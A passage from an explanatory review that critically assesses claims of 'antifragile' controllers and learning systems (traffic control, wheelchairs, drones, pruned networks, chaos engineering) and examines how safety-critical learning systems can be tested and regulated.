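One way to allow for this is to compare the system's result with the best possible result under the same conditions. Gheibi and Weyns did so in a second experiment, which simulated a network of 15 wireless sensors with bursts of interference like those building machinery might cause. Even with the best settings, interference raised the network's median loss of data packets from 5.25% to 8.84%. When a learner without a lifelong loop chose the settings, the loss rose from 6.23% to 19.56%. So about 3.6 of those 13.3 percentage points were unavoidable, and the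 rest came from poor choices of settings. Finding the best settings requires knowing the true effect of every option, which is seldom possible outside a simulation, for example in a hospital.

Ordinary training progress is harder to rule out as the cause of improvement. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) is about drones that must avoid one another while an attacker distorts what they observe. The paper calls a system that learns from rewards antifragile if its expected reward improves over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks. The software has several policies, each trained against attacks of a different strength, and learns which to use.

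Suppose a delivery robot has three such policies, which make 10, 14 and 18 deliveries an hour under a new attack. It averages 14 while it tries them equally often, then makes 18 once it settles on the best. Its reward has improved under attack, but if all three policies make 20 deliveries an hour without an attack, the robot has only found the policy that the attack harms least. Nearly any working learner would show a rise like this. To show that the attack helped, the researchers would need to compare the robot with a copy that had trained for as long without it.

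Performance can rise after an unusually bad start even if the system has learned nothing. Suppose a robot's skill never changes, and luck alone decides whether it makes 10, 12 or 14 deliveries an hour during a closure, with equal odds. If it makes 10 an hour in the first recorded closure, it has a two in three chance of doing better in the next, and the expected gain is 2 deliveries an hour. Hospitals are likely to mistake such a gain for learning, because they tend to buy new software just after something has gone badly wrong.

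A ceiling on performance has the opposite effect and hides real learning. System A could gain up to 0.70 after its first dip, while B could gain only 0.05. An engineer could instead measure the share of the shortfall that the system removes. By this measure, A removes 0.20 of 0.70, or 29%, and a system that goes from 0.95 to 0.97 removes 40%. But near the ceiling, small changes in performance shift this measure sharply, since a slip from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the shortfall.

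Finally, there may be too few disturbances to tell learning from luck. If a system never changes and its scores vary at random without ties, the chance that n scores come out in rising order is

1/n! = 1/(1 × 2 × … × n)

For three dips this chance is 1 in 6, so system A's record is weak evidence that it learned anything. A hospital that tried six unchanging robots should expect one to produce a record like A's. The chance falls to 1 in 24 for four rising scores and 1 in 120 for five. But with one closure a month, five scores take five months, and by then the robot's surroundings may have changed too.

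Repeating a system's whole history helps measurement more than lengthening it. Baker and colleagues ran each learning system through many "lifetimes" with the tasks in different orders, because the results of this kind of training vary so much between runs. Even then, the results could be unclear. DF-CNN's average change was −0.44 with a standard deviation of 1.12, so it remembered more in some lifetimes and forgot more in others. Pineda and colleagues likewise averaged each random network's score over 10 starting states.

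### What else could improve

Most of these problems concern one kind of measure, the quality of a system's performance over time. Burton and colleagues report that two groups at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed others. For the delivery robot, they might work like this:

| What the measure tracks | Example of an improvement |
|---|---|
| Quality over time | Makes 16 deliveries an hour during a closure, up from 12 |
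| Generality of learning | Copes better with a failed lift after practising on closed corridors |
| Severity of the events it can handle | Keeps working with two corridors closed, where it used to manage only one |
| Effort needed to react | Finds a detour in 5 seconds instead of 60 |
| How far uncertainty spreads | Rejects a faulty sensor reading before it alters the map, instead of after it has changed the route |
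| Range of conditions covered | Handles eight of ten listed conditions, up from six |

The group that studied how uncertainty spreads compared three of these measures: quality over time, how far uncertainty spreads, and the range of conditions covered. It initially found that all three are equally suitable and interchangeable. This seems too strong, because a system can improve on one measure and not another. A robot that learns to find detours faster improves in quality without covering any new conditions, while one that learns to cross wet floors covers a new condition but may still be just as slow when a route is closed. The measures might agree for a system that improves in every respect.

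The range of conditions is a more practical measure than quality, because "eight of ten" gives the level as well as the change. But the hospital still has to draw up the list, which will leave out any disturbance nobody thought of. Generality is the most relevant measure for an autonomous system, because its next disturbance will rarely be exactly like the last. It is also the one measure that a performance curve can't provide, since the curve doesn't record what caused each dip.

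The group that proposed using severity noticed that it works only if engineers can measure it independently of the damage. If they judge a closure's severity by the number of deliveries lost, every improvement in the robot makes the closures look milder. Such judgements can also vary greatly with the method used. When *Beyond Resilience* allowed for sensors that normally move together, the share of seconds under attack that counted as clearly abnormal in the industrial test system rose from 37.1% to 79.4%.

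Even quality over time can be hard to quantify. Baker and colleagues tried to devise a measure of how well a learning system recovers after a drop in performance, but report that they did not succeed.

### Exposed and unexposed copies

Biologists have a standard test for priming, the effect in which one stress prepares an organism for the next. In *Cold regulation of plastid ascorbate peroxidases serves as a priming hub*, researchers kept four-week-old thale cress plants at 4 °C for a day or for two weeks, then at a normal temperature for five days. They then chilled some of these plants for another day, along with plants that had never been cold. *Cold-priming of chloroplast ROS signalling is developmentally regulated* used the same pattern. The researchers chilled half the plants, waited five or seven days, and chilled half of the plants in each group, so some were chilled twice, some only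 the first time, some only the second, and some never.

Plants of one strain are only similar, but engineers can copy a robot's software exactly. A test for the hospital could go as follows:

1. Install the same software on two groups of robots, chosen at random.
2. Give both groups the same hours of work, the same amount of retraining and the same human help, but let only one group meet closures.
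3. Save each robot's software, and restore the saved version before every test so that no test prepares it for the next.
4. Test both groups on the same new disturbances, such as a closure in a different corridor and a failed lift, and on a day when nothing goes wrong.
5. Put the original software and a rival robot through the same tests.

The last step supplies the other baselines. With made-up results, the main comparison might look like this:

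| Deliveries per hour | Ordinary day | New closure |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that never met a closure | 20.5 | 13 |
| Robots that practised on closures | 21 | 16 |

Practice with closures adds 3 deliveries an hour in the new closure. It also adds half a delivery an hour on ordinary days, so about 2.5 of the 3 come from handling closures better. Both groups face the same closure after the same amount of work, so neither an easier disturbance nor ordinary training can explain the difference. Assigning the groups at random makes it less likely that one was better from the start.

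When comparing systems, it is easy to overlook whether they received equal human help. In the gas study, the operator gave the lifelong-learning classifier extra labels whenever it encountered an unfamiliar pattern, so its lead over the online classifier may come partly from this help. The before-and-after test in *Beyond Resilience* has no comparison group without the disturbance, so it couldn't show that the disturbance was necessary for improvement.

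The new disturbances should differ in kind and in strength. Jin argues that observing a system along a single path is not enough and that researchers have to expose it to different levels of stress. As for kind, *Defence priming in Arabidopsis* pooled 267 experiments on thale cress and found no general advantage when the same organism primed the plants and later attacked them. Robots may well be different. A robot that has memorised one detour would do well in the same corridor but gain nothing when the lift fails, and only a test that includes both situations would show this.

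The test also has to count what the system loses while it practises. Wesener and Tietjen (2019), in *Primed to be strong, primed to be fast*, modelled microbes that grow more slowly while they prepare for stress. With the model's default growth rate and a 30% reduction in growth during preparation, the population enters the later stress about 25% smaller than an unprepared one. To catch up during a long stress, it would have to start its defence after 1 unit of time instead of 5. In the model, a stronger defence was best in long stresses, and an earlier or faster one in short stresses. A hospital that tested its robots only in one-hour closures could therefore choose the wrong kind of learning for week-long closures.

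The main obstacle is the number of robots required. If the number of deliveries per robot during a closure has a standard deviation of 4, the hospital needs about 28 robots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 deliveries at the 5% significance level. To detect a gain of 1.5, it needs about 112 in each group. Few hospitals own that many, so most tests of this kind will have to use simulations, as Jin recommends when real experiments are limited. The results will apply to the ward only if the simulated closures cause the same difficulties as real ones.

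## Do experiments show controllers that gain from disturbances?

Researchers have built controllers they call antifragile and tested them against traffic surges, flat tyres and attacks on sensors. Most of these controllers performed better than the ones they were compared with, but a controller can do that even if every disturbance makes its own performance worse.

The two-corridor robot makes an absolute gain because it is faster on varied days than on steady ones. The robot that learns to pass people more smoothly only has a smaller loss, because it still makes fewer deliveries in packed corridors than in empty ones. A robot that gets faster with practice, whether or not there are disturbances, shows ordinary learning. To tell an absolute gain from a smaller loss, researchers have to report how the controller performs without the disturbance and how its rivals perform with it.

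### Traffic entering a city centre

*Antifragile perimeter control*, first released in 2024 and revised since, describes the most detailed of these experiments. Its simulated city has a centre and a surrounding region, and traffic lights on the boundary between them let through 10% to 90% of the vehicles that want to cross. The controller resets that share every three minutes. More vehicles in the centre mean more completed trips, up to a critical number of vehicles. Beyond it, each extra vehicle slows the others so much that fewer trips finish, until traffic stops. The controller has to keep the centre close to the critical number without going over.

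The researchers started from an existing controller based on reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. They gave it two more inputs: how fast the number of vehicles is changing, and whether that change is speeding up. They also reduced the reward when the number of vehicles in the centre approaches the critical number too quickly or passes it, so the software learns to leave a margin. Abrupt changes to the lights reduce the reward too.

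They compared this controller with the original learning controller and with model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the traffic to plan ahead. When the disturbance was a loss of road capacity, they also tested a version of model predictive control that estimates the lost capacity.

Each test run had 75 simulated three-hour peak periods. The first 50 had no disturbances and served as training. In the other 25, the disturbance grew in equal steps. It was either extra traffic in the centre, up to 12,000 vehicles (about a third of normal demand), or a loss of up to 30% of the centre's capacity, as roadworks or bad weather might cause. The researchers tested the learning controllers on each new disturbance before letting them train on it. They also ran versions in which the size of the disturbance varied at random around the rising trend, and versions that used only measurements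 a real city could collect. They repeated every scenario 25 times.

The main measure was the total time that all vehicles spent in the network. Compared with the original learning controller, the new one saved this much:

| Disturbance | Average saving | Saving at the last and largest step |
|---|---|---|
| Extra traffic | 10.7% | 27.6% |
| Extra traffic, varying at random | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| Extra traffic, realistic measurements | 4.8% | 8.4% |
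| Lost capacity | 18.5% | 41.9% |
| Lost capacity, varying at random | 15.3% | 28.1% |
| Lost capacity, realistic measurements | 9.9% | 25.8% |

The conventional methods also did well. Model predictive control saved 13.0% at the largest surge of traffic, and the version that estimates lost capacity saved 31.6% at the largest loss of capacity. The new controller's advantage came largely from keeping the boundary nearly closed for longer when demand began to fall after the peak. The original controller soon let more vehicles in, although the centre was already over its critical number.

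These savings are large, but they are relative to another controller. The study reports no case in which traffic moved better with a disturbance than without one.

Its definition of antifragility doesn't require that. A controller is antifragile if the total time rises more and more slowly as disturbances grow, which makes the cost curve concave. The researchers check this through the skewness of the 25 total times:

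s = (1/25) Σ [(Tᵢ − μ)/σ]³

Here Tᵢ is the total time in period i, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. Because the disturbances grow in equal steps, s is zero if the total time rises in a straight line, positive if it rises faster and faster, and negative if it levels off. If the added time grew with the square of the disturbance, s would be about 0.6. These are the final values:

| Disturbance | Original learning controller | Model predictive control | Antifragile controller |
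|---|---|---|---|
| Extra traffic | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Extra traffic, varying at random | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Lost capacity | About 1 or more | About 1 or more | 0.54 |
| Lost capacity, varying at random | 0.75 | More than 1 | 0.73 |

Every value is positive, so by the study's own test every controller was fragile, including the one it calls antifragile. That controller lost less from disturbances than the others did. The researchers accept this and claim only that it is "relatively more antifragile". They think fully antifragile traffic control may be impossible because road networks are naturally fragile.

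Even a negative skewness would not have shown that the controller performs better with disturbances than without them. Suppose a surge adds 30 minutes to the average journey and a surge twice as large adds 40. The curve is concave, but both surges still make journeys longer.

A controller's score on this measure can also improve when it fails completely. Once traffic has stopped, a larger disturbance can add only limited extra time, so the curve straightens and the skewness falls. Under randomly varying losses of capacity, the original learning controller's skewness reached 0.96 and then dropped to 0.75, almost level with the antifragile controller's, because the network was in gridlock. The fragile delivery robot had a positive Jensen gain for a similar reason.

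A flatter curve may also come partly from practice, because the learning controllers kept training over the same 25 periods in which the disturbances grew. When the researchers cut the new controller's learning rates to a quarter, the total time at the largest surge rose from about 29,000 to 62,000 vehicle-hours, and the skewness rose from 0.43 to 0.98. Removing the reward for leaving room to spare added only about 3% to the total time at the largest loss of capacity and raised the skewness from 0.54 to 0.67. The two checks used different disturbances, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent antifragility depends on how fast the controller learns.

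When the researchers added the design to three other learning algorithms, it cut total time by roughly 25% to 35%. They also simulated central Zurich, using data from its traffic detectors. They based the disturbances on ten record traffic levels from 2021, the largest of which was 24.5% above the 2020 average. The new controller again had the lowest total time and skewness. However, the researchers had to move the starting points of some trips to the other side of the city's bridges so that the boundary controls had enough traffic to regulate.

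### A robotic wheelchair with faulty wheels

Unlike a traffic controller, which can use spare capacity, a robotic wheelchair has to follow a planned path on schedule. *Antifragile Control Systems* (Axenie and Saveriano, 2023) describes a wheelchair controller in which a fast inner loop runs the motors and a slower outer loop corrects the wheelchair's position. A switching rule pushes the wheelchair firmly back whenever it strays from the path. The controller also overshoots slightly on some bends, which the researchers interpret as building up capacity for later faults.

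They compared it with three other controllers, which they labelled robust, adaptive and resilient. The robust one used another switching rule, the adaptive one used model predictive control, and the resilient one used four if-then rules that imitate a human driver. They tested only one design under each label, so a poor result for the "resilient" controller is weak evidence about resilience in general.

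The faults were a flat tyre or a periodic bump in the motor shaft, on either the left or the right wheel. In a harder test, the wheels began to slip at 10 seconds, a tyre went flat at 28 seconds and the shaft began to bump at 46 seconds.

Axenie and Saveriano call a system antifragile if some control input makes its error, the actual output minus the desired one, a convex function. This is difficult to reconcile with the traffic study, where an antifragile system has a concave cost curve. If the error is a distance from the path, a convex curve means that harm grows faster than the fault, which Taleb and Douady would call fragile. A straight line is both convex and concave, so a wheelchair whose error grew in proportion to the fault could count as both antifragile and fragile.

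The experiments don't settle the matter, because they compare the size of the error and not its curvature. Axenie and Saveriano report that their controller had the smallest position error across the faults, though by "a rather narrow margin" over the robust one. It came third at keeping the wheelchair pointed in the right direction. Error figures from before publication show how narrow the margin was. They give the root-mean-square error along the direction of travel, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily:

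| Controller | No fault | Bump on the left wheel | Added by the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antifragile | 0.0025 | 1.3766 | 1.3741 |
| Adaptive | 0.0036 | 1.3777 | 1.3741 |
| Robust | 0.0156 | 1.3897 | 1.3741 |
| Resilient | 0.6948 | 5.5747 | 4.8799 |

The bump added the same error, to four decimal places, for the antifragile, adaptive and robust controllers. A flat tyre on the left wheel added 0.1274 for all three. The antifragile controller was slightly more accurate before the faults, and its lead stayed exactly the same after them. By these figures, it neither gained from the faults nor lost less from them than its two best rivals.

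In the test with successive faults, the antifragile controller stayed closest to the path, and its error sometimes fell further just before the next fault. The researchers think this brings them closer to confirming that their controller gains from faults. But a falling error after a fault shows only recovery, unless it drops below the error of a wheelchair that had no faults.

### Drones that switch policies under attack

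Unlike the wheelchair's controller, which follows fixed rules, the drone software in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) chooses among several policies. The drone has to reach a destination without hitting moving obstacles while an attacker distorts what it observes. The researchers trained one standard policy and four others in which an adversary controlled between 10% and 40% of each action during training.

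The software measures how far an attack shifts each policy's estimates of future reward, and treats a small shift as a sign that the policy is working well under the attack. For each policy, it keeps a running estimate of how likely that policy is to do well, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. It then draws a random value from each estimate and uses the policy with the highest draw, so it can pick uncertain policies as well as good ones. It gradually gives older results less weight, so it can switch policies when the attack changes.

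This design is sensible because no single policy was best at every attack strength. The policy trained with 30% interference had the smallest shift at most strengths, but the one trained with 20% did better at one.

In 100 simulated flights with four obstacles, the switching software earned rewards about 50% higher on average than the other methods. It also had about 5% more conflict-free flights than a policy trained against an adversary and about 10% more than another robust method. In a separate test, the attacker gave the drone a slightly false position. The switching software stayed close to its intended path, while the other methods overcorrected. These comparisons show that the switching software lost less under attack than the other methods. The choice of switching rule mattered less, since other rules earned similar rewards, though with fewer conflict-free flights.

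Panda and Guo offer a proof of antifragility. Their definition, like the one in *Meta Policy Switching*, requires expected reward to improve over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks. The drone doesn't have to do better than it would have without an attack.

The proof starts from an assumption about how much harm an attack can do:

|Rₖ − R₀| ≤ L dₖ

Rₖ is the expected reward of policy k under attack, R₀ is the standard policy's reward with no attack, dₖ is the shift in policy k's estimates, and L is a constant. Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 deliveries an hour without an attack, and L is 2. For three policies with different shifts, the assumption gives these limits:

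| Policy | Shift | Fewest deliveries per hour | Most deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 3 | 14 | 26 |
| C | 1 | 18 | 22 |

The software gradually settles on policy C, which has the smallest shift. This raises the guaranteed minimum to 18 deliveries, which is still 2 below the rate without an attack. Under the assumption, policy C could make up to 22, but the proof doesn't show that it makes more than 20. Policy C might not be the best choice, because policy A could be making 30.

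Panda and Guo's main theorem is that the expected reward keeps rising in the long run, at a rate above zero, if the attack changes slowly or stays constant for long stretches. Their argument has two gaps. First, they show that the guaranteed minimum rises and conclude that the reward does too. If all three policies in the table actually make 18 deliveries an hour, switching from A to C raises the minimum from 10 to 18 without increasing deliveries. Second, once the software has settled on policy C, the shift stops shrinking and the minimum stops rising. A reward whose rate of increase stayed above some positive number forever would eventually pass any limit, and no robot can make infinitely many deliveries an hour.

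Even settling on one policy is less certain than the study's other theorem implies. According to that theorem, the probability of choosing the policy with the smallest shift approaches 1 while the attack stays the same. But in the experiments, each new result multiplied the weight of older ones by 0.8. The weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on never add up to more than 5, so the software never has more than about five results' worth of evidence on any policy and will keep trying the others from time to time. This forgetting helps it notice a new attack but leads to some poor choices while the attack stays the same.

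The theory also treats variation in the attack as a cost. Its limit on regret, the reward lost through poor choices, is proportional to

√(K M T log T)

where K is the number of policies, M the number of times the attack changes and T the number of steps. With four times as many changes, the limit doubles. It grows more slowly than the number of changes, which resembles Jin's definition of antifragility, but an upper limit on regret doesn't reveal the shape of the regret itself. And if the attack changed every few steps, the software would have no time to find the best policy.

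At most, the theorem's argument supports convergence towards the policy that the attack shifts least, as long as the attack stays nearly constant. This is useful, but it is ordinary learning about which of several existing policies to use, so the theorem does not show a gain from the attack.

### Neural networks with parameters removed

The drone's policies are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called parameters. In *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023) studied which parameters are fragile or antifragile in networks used to classify images, not in controllers. They set some parameters to zero, which they call internal stress, and altered the images slightly to cause mistakes, which they call external stress. They used four network designs and three standard image collections.

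They describe antifragility informally as the case in which stress improves the network's performance. That would be an absolute gain, but their formal definition requires much less. It compares the damaged network with a baseline whose accuracy falls in proportion to the share of parameters removed. The score adds up the differences over all levels of damage:

score = Σ (accuracy of the damaged network − baseline accuracy) × Δα

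Δα is the size of each step in the damage. The parameters are antifragile if the score is above a small threshold, fragile if it is below minus that threshold, and robust in between. Here is how a network might score with made-up figures, which give accuracy as a share of the intact network's:

| Parameters removed | Baseline | Damaged network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
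| 25% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With steps of 0.25, the score is 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16. The parameters are therefore antifragile by this measure, although every removal made the network less accurate. By the same standard, a hospital's fleet of ten robots would be antifragile if taking five out of service reduced deliveries by 20%. The fleet would be robust if deliveries fell by exactly half, although most engineers use "robust" to mean the opposite.

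The score detects spare capacity. Engineers have long known that they can remove many of a network's parameters with little effect, and they use this to make networks smaller. The result is a smaller loss than a deliberately pessimistic baseline predicts. Pravin and colleagues report that removing parameters occasionally improves accuracy, which is an absolute gain, but they don't reserve the label "antifragile" for those cases.

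The scores have a practical use. When the researchers retrained only the robust and antifragile parameters, two families of networks became more accurate on altered images. Some parameters also kept the same classification across different image datasets. But the improvement comes from retraining. Removing parameters does not train the network, so removing them again will have the same effect.

### Language-model agents and physical machines

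Newer work on language-model agents makes more modest claims. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (May 2026) does not claim that its teams of agents improve under stress. It applies stress through the content of the questions, whereas earlier software research mostly used crashes and delays.

*Hell or High Water* (2025) tests whether agents recover from a failure much closer to a blocked corridor, not whether they gain from it. A tool that the agent needs stops working, and the agent receives an error message with an instruction to try a different one. Even with this instruction, the agents did not reliably find a backup plan. Among models whose parameters are public, large ones did far better than small ones. Language models have advanced a great deal since that test, so newer agents may well do better.

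The best examples of models that improve because of attacks are projects *Position* cites in which people write inputs that fool a language model. Researchers train the model on those inputs, and people then try to fool the improved version. Because the model learns from the attacks themselves, this process is closer to the Hydra than the traffic or wheelchair controllers are. It could meet the condition on post-disruption gain in *Beyond Resilience*, but not the Dagstuhl definition, because the model doesn't improve itself. The projects also leave open whether the same amount of ordinary training data would have helped as much.

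The simulated hospital robot of Benecchi and colleagues (2026) learned from failed requests. Among systems that improve while running, it comes closest to a learned gain from disturbances.

The traffic, wheelchair and drone studies all rely on simulation. Pravin and colleagues tested working image classifiers, but only on standard image datasets. None of these four studies reports a test on a physical machine or a system in everyday use. *Beyond Resilience* used an industrial test system with real control hardware, but reports no measurement of adaptive gain from its 14 attacks.

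Simulation is a reasonable place to start, because blocking a real city centre 25 times to train a controller would be too disruptive. But a simulation includes only the difficulties its designers put in. For example, it may model a flat tyre only as a shrinking wheel radius, leaving out the change in grip and the chance that the tyre comes off the rim.

Learning controllers can be tested on physical machines. In *Closed-Loop Error Learning Control for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2021), researchers drove a tracked robot along a path. Once the robot had settled, it was on average about 12 centimetres off the path with a conventional controller and about 3 centimetres off with a controller that learned from its own errors. The researchers describe this as more accurate tracking. It is ordinary learning, even though the relative improvement is larger than any in the traffic study.

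Researchers could use a similar robot, with wheel faults instead of corridor closures, to compare two copies of the same software, one exposed to the faults and one not. Neither the traffic study nor the drone study compared exposed and unexposed copies, even in simulation, where a second copy requires only more computing time.

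## Can a safety-critical system be allowed to learn from disturbances?

Engineers have to cause faults to compare a robot that has practised on them with one that has not. In a hospital, a robot still learning to handle a broken lift may lose a blood sample or block a fire door. Engineers therefore have to decide which disturbances are worth causing, and whether to cause them on the ward or only in a simulation.

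### Causing failures on purpose

Ordinary work teaches a robot little about rare events. If a lift breaks down with the robot inside once every two years, the robot needs about ten years to experience five breakdowns. The code that handles such events also seldom runs, so nobody notices if a later update breaks it. Broken error-handling code can turn a small fault into a large one. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) cites a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to mishandled non-fatal errors.

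Engineers can avoid the wait through fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults and watching how the system responds. Chaos engineering, which Basiri and colleagues practised at Netflix, uses fault injection in controlled experiments on large networked systems to build confidence that they can withstand turbulent conditions in real use. Netflix's Chaos Monkey crashes servers only during working hours, when engineers can step in. Once a month the company also rehearses the loss of an entire region of Amazon's data centres. Netflix can't switch off Amazon's region, so it redirects customers as though the region had failed.

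Basiri and colleagues illustrate the method with a service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching. Engineers divide a small share of customers into two groups and make the service appear broken for one group. They compare how many videos each group starts per second. If the numbers match, viewers can manage without the service for a while. If they differ, the engineers have found a weakness they can fix before a real failure.

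A hospital could do the same by marking the main corridor as closed on the maps of five robots and leaving the maps of another five unchanged. This requires no physical barrier, and a technician can remove the marking in seconds. Monperrus traces the idea of testing live systems this way to 1975, when the computer scientists Yau and Cheung proposed adding fake "ghost planes" to an air traffic control system. If every ghost plane landed safely, people could trust the system with real ones. But a controller guiding a ghost plane has less attention for real planes, so even a simulated disturbance can do harm.

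### Who learns from an injected fault?

A robot that turns back at a hundred pretend barriers in exactly the same way will be no better at the next one. Monperrus makes the same point about fault tolerance in general, that extra faults can improve a mechanism only if it learns from them. He argues that injected faults help mainly through their effect on the "engineering ecosystem". Engineers who know that servers will crash take recovery seriously, and they learn from each crash. At Netflix, all engineers came to design their services to survive the loss of a server.

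Yet Monperrus also calls software antifragile if it injects faults into itself during real use, because this keeps its error-handling code working. *Beyond Resilience* is stricter. It calls chaos engineering "the verb" and antifragility "the noun", and cites Monperrus in support, although he applies the term more broadly. The stricter view is more convincing, because exercising the code stops it from decaying but doesn't improve it. People made the improvements at Netflix, so these could count as antifragility under Grassi and colleagues' definition but not under the Dagstuhl one.

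Injected faults also cause losses, and Monperrus considers the balance between losses and gains the key measurement in antifragile software engineering. Suppose the hospital loses 16 deliveries in a monthly drill, and what the robots learn saves 4 deliveries an hour in real closures. The drill then gains more deliveries than it loses if real closures total more than four hours a month. This calculation works for linen but not for biopsies, because no number of extra linen deliveries makes up for a lost biopsy.

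Unlike a server crash, a robot's fall down the stairs can't be fixed with a restart. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, names irreversible mechanical actions as one difficulty in applying chaos engineering to robots, and injects the faults in simulation instead. In the simulation, a robot arm moves blocks around a table, directed by either a language model or a fixed script. The faults were outdated sensor readings, a slipping grip, targets beyond the arm's reach and corrupted plans.

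When the faults were in the sensors or the arm, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 attempts. Corrupted plans stopped the language model in all 15 attempts but had no effect on the script, which doesn't send its plans as text. A checking program rejected each corrupted plan before the arm moved, which was safe but left the block where it was. The experiment showed where the design was weak, but neither planner learned from it.

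### The real system or a digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model that stays up to date with data from the real system. Grassi and colleagues propose using one to provoke knowledge changes. The software first makes a modified copy of its model, for example one in which a node has failed. It then either makes the same change to the real system and observes the result, or simulates the change. In both cases, it analyses what happened and updates the model. The two options have different strengths:

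| | Real system | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers see | What the change really does | What the simulator predicts |
| What they can change | Mainly the system itself | The system and its surroundings |
| Main danger | The test stops the service or hurts someone | The simulator is wrong about extreme conditions |

The middle row matters a great deal for robots because a hospital can switch off a robot's camera to test it, but can't fill its corridors with flu patients for the same purpose. In a digital twin, the hospital can simulate crowds of any size and find the point at which the robots stop working properly.

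Basiri and colleagues would test the real system even if they had a complete copy, because artificial customers never behave quite like real ones. Software teams therefore try to limit the damage. A literature review also titled *Chaos Engineering* (2024) describes starting with small faults, increasing them gradually, keeping a way to restore the normal state, and limiting the "blast radius", the part of the system that a fault can affect. The hospital might start by testing one robot that carries only linen.

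Simulations can fail in less obvious ways. Joy set the arm's sensor readings to arrive about 0.56, 1.02 or 1.5 seconds late. But the simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner asked for a reading, so all three settings produced the same half-second delay. Joy noticed and reported this, but an engineer who had not checked might have concluded that the arm could tolerate a delay of 1.5 seconds.

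A compromise between the two methods is to test real hardware in an artificial environment, the subject of a talk by Lee Barford of Keysight that Burton and colleagues include. The equipment feeds physical signals to the machine's sensors, and the simulation responds to what the machine does. This can expose a real car's control system to a crash that is too dangerous to stage, or a situation too rare to appear in ordinary training data.

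Running a twin also takes time. Grassi and colleagues' software took about two minutes to find a better malware network for 400 nodes, and this time grew with roughly the square of the number of nodes or somewhat faster. A larger network needs more candidate designs, and each one takes longer to simulate. If the pattern continued, a network of 6,400 nodes would need between 8 and 40 hours, during which the real malware could keep spreading.

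### Disturbances nobody modelled

A twin can fill gaps in the data, but it is less able to make up for gaps in the model it is built on. If the model has a format for describing attacks, the software can simulate attacks stronger than any on record. But in the malware example, the engineers falsely assumed that an infection could not cross from one type of machine to another. A twin built on that assumption will never show such a crossing, however many attacks it simulates.

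A test on the real network could show this, because real machines aren't limited to the behaviour the engineers assumed. Someone still has to choose the fault, but its consequences may be unexpected. Basiri and colleagues describe such a failure at Netflix, where a service returned a temporary error and a cache, which stores answers for reuse, stored the error by mistake. Other programs that made the same request then received the error too. Similarly, a staged lift fault might send ten robots to the other lift, where their queue blocks a fire door. A twin would reveal this only if its designers had modelled queues and fire doors.

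The real system can therefore reveal more unexpected disturbances than the twin, but a disturbance there can also hurt someone. Building fewer assumptions into the twin, as Grassi and colleagues recommend, could expose some of the disturbances that nobody anticipated, but not those it still could not represent.

The larger search could also become impractical. If ten kinds of disturbance can occur alone or together, there are 1,023 combinations, which would take about 34 hours to search at two minutes each. With twenty kinds, there are more than a million combinations, and the search would take about four years.

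### A maximum risk and a minimum usefulness

Burton and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl seminar's safety group described a system by how its risk and usefulness change over time. Risk has to stay below a maximum and usefulness above a minimum. The group's basic resilient system stays within the risk limit during a disturbance but may become useless. A more resilient one also remains useful. An antifragile system improves on both measures, and its controller may extend the range of conditions in which the system can operate safely.

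Suppose the hospital accepts at most 5 collisions per million trips and wants at least 10 deliveries an hour. With made-up figures, a robot might go through these stages:

| | Collisions per million trips | Deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 3 | 20 |
| Waits at a barrier | 1 | 0 |
| Tries an unfamiliar route | 8 | 14 |
| Has learned the route | 2 | 22 |

The robot ends up safer and more useful than before, but it is unsafe while it tries the new route. An average over the whole period could hide this, so the limit has to apply at every stage. The hospital could make the robot explore at night or at half speed, which would lower the risk but delay the benefit. The group points out that waiting isn't always safe either. A robot that stops in front of a fire door is dangerous, and so is a car that stops in the fast lane.

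The group left open how to keep a system safe after it changes. A hospital needs about 3 million collision-free trips to be 95% confident that its robots collide on fewer than one trip in a million. A hundred robots that each make 20 trips an hour around the clock would take about two months. If the robots learn something new every week, most of those trips are evidence about earlier versions of their software.

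Another Dagstuhl group, which discussed engineering, described the same conflict. Designers have to define the robot's task narrowly enough to check that the robot is safe, but broadly enough to let it adapt. Testers also have to show that the robot has improved in situations that its specification doesn't mention.

The group on legal and ethical concerns concluded that designers can't settle all such questions in advance if the system will adapt. It worried that people would lose control over decisions that affect them. For example, if the robots learned a timetable that suited their routes, nurses might have to plan their rounds around it. The group wanted requirements that machines can interpret, that don't conflict, and that aren't so cautious they rule out useful services. It acknowledged that such requirements are hard to write because people often disagree about what is ethical.

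### Planning changes before approval

Regulators have dealt with part of this problem by treating planned changes differently from unplanned ones. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) covers machinery, which would include a delivery robot but not a self-driving car. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, made after the machine is on the market or in use. The change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk so much that the machine needs certain extra protection. Changes that a machine makes by learning therefore fall outside the definition if the manufacturer planned them.

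EU law is stricter when learning affects safety functions. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. This could include a learning component that stops a robot when it detects a person, but probably not one that only learns quicker routes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on planning for medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives guidance on plans for changing a device's AI software. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains that a manufacturer can use such a plan to update the software after clearance or approval without a new application for each change the plan covers.

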